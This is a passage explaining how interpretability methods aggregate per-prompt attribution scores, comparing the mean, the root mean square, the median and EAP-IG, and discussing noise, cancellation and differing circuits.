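| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.24 |

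The mean preserves completeness but gives $a$ no credit, because $a$'s positive and negative credits cancel. EAP-IG averages the signed scores before taking absolute values, so it would also give a score of zero to an edge that behaved like $a$. Apollo Research's root mean square, the square root of the average squared credit, gives $a$ nonzero credit, but the credits then add up to 3.24, although the output rose by 2 each time.

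Apollo Research also applied integrated gradients to a measure of the function's overall size, but cancellation occurred there too. The post describes the root mean square as workable in practice, not as a principled solution.

Noise also increases the root mean square, because its square equals the squared mean plus the variance. A unit with no effect but a noisy gradient estimate therefore gets a positive score. This is a serious drawback for EAP, whose estimates often vary by more than their mean. Reporting the mean alongside the root mean square would distinguish a steady contribution from a variable one, but it would not show whether the variation came from the model or from the estimate.

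The median has a different weakness, which is that it gives 0 for any unit whose credit is 0 on more than half the prompts. A unit with a credit of 1 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a median of 0 but a mean of 0.4. In Méloux and colleagues' later-year experiment, summing the scores over prompts gave a circuit of 16 edges, and taking the median gave one of 10. The two circuits shared at most three edges.

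A commenter on Apollo Research's post suggested studying inputs individually, since averages can lose details specific to rare cases. One of the researchers replied that for a single input, the direction that matters in a layer is trivially the direction of its activation vector. Finding directions that the network reuses requires many inputs.
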